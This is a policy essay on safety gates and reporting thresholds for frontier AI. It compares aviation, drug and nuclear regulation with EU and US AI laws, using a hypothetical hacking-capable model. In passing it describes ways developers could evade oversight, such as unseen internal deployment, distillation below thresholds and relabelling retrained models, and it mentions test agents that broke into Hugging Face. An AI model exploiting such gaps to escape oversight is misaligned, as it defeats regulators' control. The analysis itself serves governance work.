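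NASA's review of whether a rocket is fit to launch is a safety gate, but NASA also wants the launch to go ahead. On the evening of 27 January 1986, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. A shuttle was due to launch the next morning, in weather forecast to be far colder than at any earlier launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints and let hot gas escape. They recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight.

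The Marshall managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, talked among themselves, overruled their engineers and told NASA that the company supported the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that NASA had put the engineers in the position of having to prove that it was unsafe to fly. They couldn't, because they had damaged seals from earlier flights but little data on how seals behaved in such cold. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. A gate at which missing data is a reason to stop would have kept the shuttle on the ground, just as the FDA can hold a drug trial when it has too little information.

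The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA was under pressure to fly more often, with a target of 24 flights a year, and that the officials with the final say never heard about the engineers' objection. Schedule pressure was only part of the explanation. After seal damage on earlier flights, NASA had formally barred further launches until it dealt with the problem, but then waived the bar for flight after flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision for years, argued that the managers had gradually come to accept the damage as normal and mostly believed they were following the rules.

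NASA set up a separate safety office after the *Challenger* accident. But in 2003, when engineers worried that foam had damaged the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, they again had to prove the danger before managers would act. *Columbia* broke up on its return, killing another seven people. A safety gate can therefore turn into a project gate without any change to the written rules, if the people running it start treating a halt as the decision that needs justifying.

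### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out much of the certification work on its behalf. It has far too few engineers to check every part of a large aircraft, and the people who designed a system often understand it best. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to a group of Boeing employees, and had delegated 79 of 91 by the end.

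New software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA engineers reviewing it did not fully understand the change. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. This classification exempted MCAS from the strictest requirements, under which no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

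The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have 15 more crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

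The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was in charge of the approval gate for the 737 MAX, but many of the people checking Boeing's work depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. In a 2016 survey of these employees, which congressional investigators later published, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2020, Congress limited what the FAA can delegate on new and safety-critical features.

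Boeing also applied to amend a type certificate from the 1960s, so parts of the aircraft didn't have to meet the newest rules. AI developers could similarly avoid newer rules by presenting a heavily retrained model as a minor update to one a regulator has already approved.

Delegation has already come up in proposals for AI. In a framework published in August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wants government examiners to check developers against binding federal standards from the start. Private verifiers would assist only later, once the market for their services is strong enough that developers can't capture them. This would cost the government more at the beginning, but it would avoid handing over the checks before anyone in government has learned to do them.

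### Certification for AI models

*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's process to frontier models. The adapted process would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeds a high threshold, so a developer would have to declare its plans before training. The hypothetical model Larch, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, shows what each step would involve.

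Larch's developer first applies for a *training authorization*. The application describes the model, gives a timeline for training, estimates how the model's abilities will develop, and includes verification of the agreed safety and security measures. If the regulator refuses, the developer can't start training. The regulator can't test Larch for hacking ability yet, but it can test whether an intruder could steal the weights.

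While the regulator monitors training, the two sides draw up the certification basis and a plan for meeting it. The regulator writes the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer proposes experiments to show that Larch meets each one. For example, the regulator might require that customers can't use Larch to break into a hospital's network, and the developer might propose giving skilled hackers two weeks to get past the filters. If a checkpoint is much better at hacking than the developer forecast, the two sides can add requirements before training ends.

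After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks whether the results satisfy the requirements. If they do, the regulator issues a *model deployment card*, which sets the conditions for lawful use. It also issues instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. Larch's card might allow access through the developer's website but forbid publishing the weights, and its instructions might require the developer to monitor for attacks and repeat certain tests.

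The proposal identifies five difficulties with putting this into practice:

- A developer could deploy a model without permission, for example inside the company.
- The regulator needs a complete list of specific requirements that a developer can actually demonstrate.
- Each requirement needs a reliable experiment.
- A compute threshold may fail to filter out models that are safe.
- The process must not burden developers so much that American innovation suffers.

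Internal use is probably harder to control than it looked in 2024, because companies now give models privileged work before release. An airline can't easily hide that it is flying an uncertified jet, but a developer's staff can start using a new model for real work with no visible sign outside the building. To detect this, the regulator would have to inspect records of what the company's computers were doing.

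The missing experiments are an even bigger problem. GAO's investigators showed that the chatbots' safeguards were weak by getting past them, but a failed attempt would have been much less informative. If Larch's filters survive two weeks of attacks, a better team might still get through in the third week. Aircraft engineers also struggle to prove that something won't happen, so they rely on known failure rates and backup parts. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and two filters built from similar models may miss the same attack.

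*Certified Safe* supports its choice of the FAA by claiming that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. This record is impressive, but it also reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control. It excludes the 737 MAX crashes because they happened on foreign airlines, even though the FAA had certified the design. In January 2025, just after that period, a collision near Washington killed 67 people.

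### Borrowing from medicine and nuclear power

In *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop took the FDA as their model instead. They were most interested in how the FDA stays involved with a product. Its staff talk to developers before and during trials, inspect companies' data and facilities, and collect reports of harm after approval. Stein and Dunlop wanted AI regulators to have similar access throughout a model's life. Under their proposal, developers would bear the burden of proof at the approval gates, and industry fees would help pay for the regulator's work. The fees would help the regulator pay for specialists, but they could also make it financially dependent on the companies it oversees, a criticism the FDA already faces.

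The comparison with drugs is weaker when it comes to what the regulator would approve. The FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular disease, at a particular dose. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a regulator would have no similarly specific benefit to weigh against its risks. It could approve Larch only for checking a bank's software, but someone would then have to enforce that limit on customers who can type anything into the model.

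*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short unsigned policy paper from November 2026, borrows mainly from nuclear safety. It proposes that government agencies and national laboratories create a common scale of hazard levels for AI, with safeguards to match each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. The idea comes from the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and from laboratory biosafety levels.

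The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far a serious accident could do harm: beyond the site, across the site or only close by. The category depends largely on the amount and type of radioactive material present, and officials assign it as if nothing would contain a release. An operator therefore can't move a dangerous facility into a lower category by promising good safeguards. Applying the same rule to AI would mean testing models with their filters switched off, so Larch would get a high rating however well its filters worked. But no unit measures Larch's ability to break into a power company the way grams measure plutonium, and six months seems very short for agreeing on one.

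Teams of federal examiners would also work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to their models and facilities. The paper compares them to federal supervisors at large banks and nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and limits how long they stay at one site, to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. Examiners at an AI company could see a dangerous internal deployment as it happened, which a regulator waiting for a pre-release report would miss. However, the paper's proposal doesn't require authorization for training, and it doesn't expressly give the examiners power to stop a release.

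It does propose a gate for defence purchases. AI tools for high-risk military and intelligence work would need documented risk assessments and independent testing before use, and contractors would have to disclose known risks. The government can enforce this as a customer. According to the paper, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. That is small compared with the private money Anthropic has raised in its initial public offering, which CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* describes as the largest in history.

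### The lack of failure data

The main objection to all these proposals is that AI regulators lack the decades of accidents and experiments that regulators of reactors, drugs and aircraft can draw on. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point in June about a proposed federal framework for frontier AI. The framework's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. There are no agreed measures of recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and no system for certifying the people who would assess them. If regulators set up an approval gate now, they might reject safe models for failing meaningless tests, or certify dangerous ones.

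Supporters can reply that the older gates began in a similar state. The federal government issued its first aircraft type certificate in 1927, decades before anyone used the one-in-a-billion standard. Companies were running licensed commercial reactors by 1960, but the first full study of the probability of reactor accidents came out in 1975. Until then, regulators relied on strong containment buildings, distance from cities and engineers' judgement of the worst credible accident.

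In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and *Certified Safe* puts the death toll at more than 100. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. Randomised trials were not yet standard, and a company could start selling unless the FDA objected within 60 days. This waiting-period gate nearly failed with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the waiting period.

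While she did so, the manufacturer gave the drug to more than a thousand American doctors for "investigational" use, which the law barely controlled. *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the United States. In 1962, Congress required proof that drugs were effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA 180 days to review an application. The reforms also created the gate before human trials. By then, a basic gate had been in place for 24 years, while Congress and the FDA learned what a better one would need.

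*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar path for AI. Regulators would start with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, and watch closely how companies carry them out. They would then replace some principles with specific rules as good practice becomes clear. Schuett and colleagues think officials are better at judging a company's methods than at writing detailed ones themselves. But they also assume that regulators currently have limited expertise and access to information, and broad principles take more skill to enforce than a checklist. They therefore want governments to build capacity urgently. Until then, a company could satisfy a vague principle with a confident report that nobody in government is able to challenge.

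The older regulators learned largely from disasters. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares today's AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents and research. According to the article, if the worst fears about losing control of AI are right, AI is the first technology for which learning from accidents would be too dangerous.

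That is a good reason to start with a stage like low-power operation or a six-person trial, where the regulator can learn a lot from a failure that harms few people. AI developers have similar early stages, such as tests in closed environments and limited internal use. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test, so a regulator would first need evidence that the test environment can contain the model.

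## Which models are covered and what triggers a report

Most frontier AI laws define which models they cover by training compute, and several set how much a developer must report based on its revenue. The table compares five laws with the main U.S. federal bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Compute figures are total arithmetic operations (FLOP), not operations per second, which measure a chip's speed.

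| Instrument | Status | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Stage of the first duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026; the Code is voluntary | 10^25 | None | Before or during training: notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the stricter tier | At or before release |
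| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the stricter tier | Before development, when large developers register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved in 2026; the state's default start date is 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the stricter tier | At or before release |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | 10^26, plus further criteria | None | Once the model qualifies, risk assessment across its life cycle |
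| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026, in committee | 10^26 | Over $50 million or $5 billion in three years for the two higher tiers, each with a spending test | Before development, when large developers register |

The United Kingdom has no law that makes frontier developers report, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies.

Registration identifies the developer and its owners to the authority but does not describe any model. The American laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework, whether or not they are preparing a new model. The last column therefore shows when an authority first receives any information, which can be long before it learns anything about a particular model.

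The EU AI Act applies to companies that sell models in Europe, wherever they train them. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of business users. Companies can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, but that Meta declined and has to prove compliance some other way.

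*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, concludes that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. It traces the high American threshold to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws kept the general threshold.

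The FRONTIER Act is the least settled of the six. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version that would keep state laws that protect people more strongly than the federal one (Targeted News Service). Ten days later there was still no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The thresholds discussed here come from the July text.

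### Estimating training compute

A language model reads its training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In many recent models, only some of the parameters work on any one token. The formula uses this smaller number, the "active" parameters.

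Suppose Larch, the hypothetical model with the hacking ability, has 200 billion active parameters and its developer pretrains it on 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining compute is then 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than twice the European threshold but about a quarter of the American one.

An inspector could check the figure from the hardware, without knowing Larch's design. If the developer used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and got 40% of that speed in practice, the chips would perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and take about 35 days to reach 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If the company's records showed the same chips training Larch for four months, its estimate would be far too low.

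The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin doesn't matter for Larch, but a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be on either side of the European threshold.

### What counts towards the total

Larch's developer now adds 8 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. Larch passes the American threshold only if the law counts this later compute.

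California's law counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same wording, and New York and Illinois modelled their laws closely on California's. The European guidelines also count later training, as well as computation used to generate artificial training data. Larch therefore becomes a frontier model under the American definition only when the reinforcement learning is about 95% complete. If the developer had not planned that much training from the start, it could have spent months on the riskiest part before anyone knew the law would apply.

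Reinforcement learning compute is also harder to count than pretraining compute. The model first generates an attempt, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and then trains on it, which takes about six. At that rate, 8 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for about 50 trillion tokens of attempts, assuming the developer trains on all of them. A developer that counted only the training step would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP for this stage and 8.4 × 10^25 overall, which is below the threshold. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally means both steps, but neither California's law nor the House bill states this explicitly.

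Under the European guidelines, a company that retrains another company's model takes on a provider's duties once its own training uses more than a third of the original compute. For Larch that would be about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than most customers could afford. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute from the original run together with the later training and sets no minimum share for the second company, so it is open to argument whether a small firm becomes a "frontier developer" by lightly retraining a frontier model that someone else has published.

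### Revenue and spending

Revenue thresholds spare small companies the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a well-funded laboratory can build a powerful model before it has any customers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that an earlier federal draft, from June 2026, would have added a revenue threshold even to its basic definition of a frontier developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bills, calls the resulting gap the "Ilya loophole". The name apparently refers to Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whose next company raised billions of dollars without selling a product.

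The FRONTIER Act removes the revenue threshold from the basic tier. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and must report serious incidents. The post's author is satisfied with this fix, but the Act still counts a developer as "large" only if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A laboratory that spends $3 billion and sells nothing stays in the basic tier, so it doesn't have to register, publish a safety framework or send the government summaries of the risks from internal use. If it never releases a model, it only has to report serious incidents.

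Anthropic's proposal, which the company has turned into a draft federal bill, requires a developer to meet only one of the two tests. It would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The laboratory with no sales would be covered because of its spending.

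The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same 36 months. They would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The forum post estimates that about five companies would qualify. The bill combines the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a developer couldn't drop a tier by moving its research into a subsidiary.

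Lawmakers can also set a threshold by the cost of one model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would cover a system if its training compute cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and it earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revenue has to come from offering the system to others, so a new model could not qualify before release. The bill would not have covered the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that model was unreleased.

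The amount of compute a developer can use before reaching a dollar threshold also depends on prices. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million rents 50 million chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If the price halves, a developer can use twice as much compute before reaching the threshold. A fixed compute threshold doesn't have this problem, although it covers more companies as the price falls.

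### Capability and risk thresholds

Compute and money can be used to identify developers worth watching, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) compares two more direct measures. Capability thresholds, which companies already use in their safety frameworks, are based on what a model can do. Risk thresholds set how much risk of harm is too much. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

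If a capability threshold covers hacking without human help, Larch has already reached it. To find out whether Larch has also passed the risk threshold, its developer would need to know how many criminals will get access to it, how often they will get past the filters, and how many of the attacks they would have carried out without it. Two careful teams could easily arrive at estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

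Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those. They also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. In *Risk Tiers* (2025), Caputo and colleagues look for a common standard, since one company may call "high" what another calls "critical".

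American law so far specifies how severe a catastrophic harm must be, but not how likely. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it doesn't quantify that comparison either. Aircraft designers, by contrast, have a numerical target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Larch's developer would choose its own thresholds and describe them in its framework, subject to minimum requirements written by a new Commerce Department official.

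A capability threshold also can't replace a compute threshold at the earliest gates. Before training there is no model to test, and afterwards the developer has to run the right tests before anyone knows whether the model has crossed the threshold. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would give a company a reason not to test for them. A compute threshold avoids this because it brings the company under the law first, and the law can then require the tests.

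### Time, modifications and activities

A fixed reporting schedule requires no measurement of the model. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule, and its outside verifiers would report at least every six months. Regular reports can pick up gradual improvements from better tools or more compute at the time of use, which a training threshold would miss. But three months is a long time for a frontier developer. OpenAI decided that Astra was fit for release less than four weeks after warning about the model's hacking abilities, so both events could have fallen between two quarterly reports.

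Another approach is to require a new report when the developer changes the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer has to report when it releases a model that is new or has a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in deployment that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its weights and adding a new feature.

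This definition would cover a decision to publish Larch's weights, even if the developer did no further training. It is less clear whether it would cover "Larch 1.1", a version given three more months of reinforcement learning and offered through the same website with the same features. That isn't obviously a change in how the company deploys the model, and the bill doesn't define a "new" model. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications. If those criteria don't cover retraining, developers could avoid a new report much as Boeing avoided some newer rules with the 737 MAX.

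According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rework of the bill would add a trigger based on what the developer is doing, requiring disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. This would cover laboratories whose most important model never goes on sale. However, developers already use AI models to write code and run experiments, so the bill will have to specify how much of the work AI must do before the requirements apply.

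The European Code of Practice combines several of these triggers. Between full risk assessments, its signatories must run lighter evaluations at points they choose. The Code suggests basing these points on elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development, user access, or the compute and tools available to the model. This flexibility can help catch changes in a model that no single trigger would, but it also lets companies choose convenient points, and two companies' results may not be comparable.

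### Repeated gates as models grow

None of these laws sets a compute threshold above 10^26 FLOP. A company could scale up a hundredfold, to 10^28 FLOP, and the next report on the model itself might not come until release. Repeated gates would require reports in between.

Anthropic once had a rule like this. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of training. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

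If a developer has just tested a model at 10^26 FLOP and its training methods stay the same, the fourfold rule puts the next gates here:

- 4 × 10^26
- 1.6 × 10^27
- 6.4 × 10^27

Another fourfold rise would lead to 2.56 × 10^28, which is past the endpoint of 10^28, so there are three gates between 10^26 and 10^28. Testing after every doubling would give six gates, and testing after every tenfold rise would give two, at 10^27 and 10^28. Smaller steps make it less likely that an unexpected ability will appear between tests, but they interrupt the developer more often and give evaluators less time to test thoroughly.

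"Effective" compute also accounts for better training methods. If a new method makes each operation twice as useful, doubling the number of operations raises effective compute fourfold, so the first gate comes earlier, at 2 × 10^26 operations. This makes the rule a better guide to capability but much harder to check from outside, because an inspector can count chips and hours, but the gain from a new method shows up only in the developer's private experiments.

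In October 2024, Anthropic changed the schedule to require a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced these triggers with a system built around safety roadmaps and periodic Risk Reports. A regulator that wanted fixed gates on the way to 10^28 would now have to write its own rule, and would probably do better to use raw compute, which it can verify.

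### Why compute has become a weaker trigger

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Sara Hooker argued more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Four developments since then have strengthened these arguments.

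As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, they can improve a particular dangerous skill without adding much to a model's total training compute. The laws count this compute, but they count a million operations the same whether those operations teach Larch to break into computers or to use French grammar.

Training thresholds don't count the compute used to run a model. Larch uses about 4 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. If a customer lets it use a million tokens on a hacking problem instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much compute. It may then solve a problem it failed to solve before, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

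Developers can also transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one through distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's outputs. If the developer has Larch write ten trillion tokens and trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them, the writing takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the training another 1.2 × 10^24. Even if both count, as they do under the European guidelines, the total is only 5.2 × 10^24, about half the European threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended law adopted California's definition, which has no such rule.

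Training has also become more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of roughly five to 14 months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, an eighth as much.

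The Chinese company DeepSeek had already shown that a strong model could fall far below the thresholds. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many standard tests. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

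### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for using training compute to find models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide which safeguards those models need. Compute tends to rise with general capability. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it against records of chips and electricity. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold also leaves out most universities and small companies without the government having to examine each one.

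The threshold has to be more accurate when being covered has more serious consequences. If the FRONTIER Act covers a harmless model from a large company, the company fills in a form, pays a fee and publishes some documents. The same error at an approval gate could delay the model by months. A rough threshold is therefore easier to justify for a report-only gate, while a regulator that can hold a model back should use test results before doing so.

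Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, but lowering the compute threshold is only a partial remedy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. A threshold low enough to catch DeepSeek's V3 would cover many more, most of them probably no more dangerous than a search engine. The European Union's power to designate individual models works better than a lower threshold, because the Commission can respond to what a small model does without changing the rules for every model of the same size. However, the Commission must first learn about the model, for example from a researcher, a customer or an incident report.

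The July version of the FRONTIER Act grants no such power, and its thresholds can only go up. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the power to raise them as a way to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Raising the compute threshold makes sense if cheap chips bring many harmless models above 10^26. But under the bill, the Commerce Department must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers build dangerous models with less compute. If the department concluded that the threshold had become too high, it would have to ask Congress for a new law, while the European Commission can raise or lower its own threshold.

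## Reports before training starts

Before training starts, a developer can tell a regulator about its plans, its computers and its security, but it has no model to test. The table shows what the developer of Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, might file in September if it planned to start pretraining on 1 October.

| Subject | What Larch's developer might report | How a regulator could check it |
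|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, then 8 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | Compare the figures with the number of chips and the length of the booking |
| Site | One data centre with 20,000 chips | Visit it and read the electricity contract |
| Security of the weights | Who will be able to copy the weights, and what would set off an alarm | Hire hackers to try to break in |
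| Predicted capabilities | Larch will solve 30% of a set of hacking tasks, up from 12% for the previous model | Repeat the previous model's test, then wait |
| Planned tests | Hacking and biology tests on three checkpoints | Ask outside experts whether the tests are hard enough |
| Stopping rule | Training pauses if a checkpoint solves half the hacking tasks | Find out who can stop the run, and have them rehearse it |

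A regulator can check most of this in September, but not the forecast of Larch's abilities. In this example the forecast is far too low, since by late February Larch can break into well-protected software without human help. A stopping rule, such as a promise to pause when a checkpoint solves half the tasks, limits the damage from such a mistake, provided that the developer runs the tests and keeps its promise.

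### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers forecast a large model's performance by first training several much smaller ones with the same methods. They record each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, and fit a curve:

loss ≈ floor + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and the floor is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The developer works out the floor, a and b from the small runs. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap between the loss and the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A gap of 1.00 at 10^21 FLOP should then shrink to 0.89 at 10^22 and 0.79 at 10^23. If the small models match these figures, the developer can extend the curve and predict a gap of 0.63 at 10^25, using about 1% of the compute the big run needs.

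According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often the model would solve a set of short programming problems, from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. But the trend was misleading for one task, which was to judge whether a past bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this until GPT-4, which did very well.

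Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast than loss. An attack on a computer network might take 20 steps and fail if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time. Steady improvement at single steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the ability to attack. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps come from such all-or-nothing scoring, and that progress looks smoother when researchers give partial credit. This helps forecasters who can measure the single steps, but the harm still depends on whether the whole attack works.

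Test results from small models may also contain too little information to forecast a large model's abilities. If a small model fails all 50 hacking tasks in a test, its true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 6%, and the two ends of that range lead to very different forecasts for the large model.

Another problem is that the loss curve describes the base model, before post-training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) showed that reinforcement learning can also follow a predictable curve, and used early results to forecast the outcome of a 100,000 chip-hour run. But the forecast holds only while the developer keeps the same method and kind of task, and their experiments mainly used mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer.

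None of these curves predicts whether a model will do what its developer intends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2024 interview that a model's "personality" can change unpredictably from one version to the next (covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*).

### The Commerce Department's quarterly reports

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American developers to tell the Commerce Department about any plans to train a model above the order's compute thresholds. A developer had to report how it would protect the training run from interference, who would own and hold the weights, and how it would guard them. It also had to share the results of its safety tests once it had any. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the government can demand information from companies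 for national defence.

The order required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second for a cluster at a single site. Running at 40% of that speed, such a cluster would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Larch's 20,000 chips have a fifth of the threshold speed, so the government would have had to learn about Larch from its developer's plans.

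In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. A company would have to say whether it had started, or planned to start within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations or the acquisition of a very large cluster. The bureau would then send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If Larch's developer had already planned the training run by early July, it would have had to file by 15 July and could have answered the questions before the end of August, a month before training began. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

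This gate required only a report, but officials would have learned of a run early enough to ask the company to change its plans. Companies answered a pilot survey in early 2024. But President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized the proposed rule. Nothing has replaced it at the federal level.

### California's SB 1047

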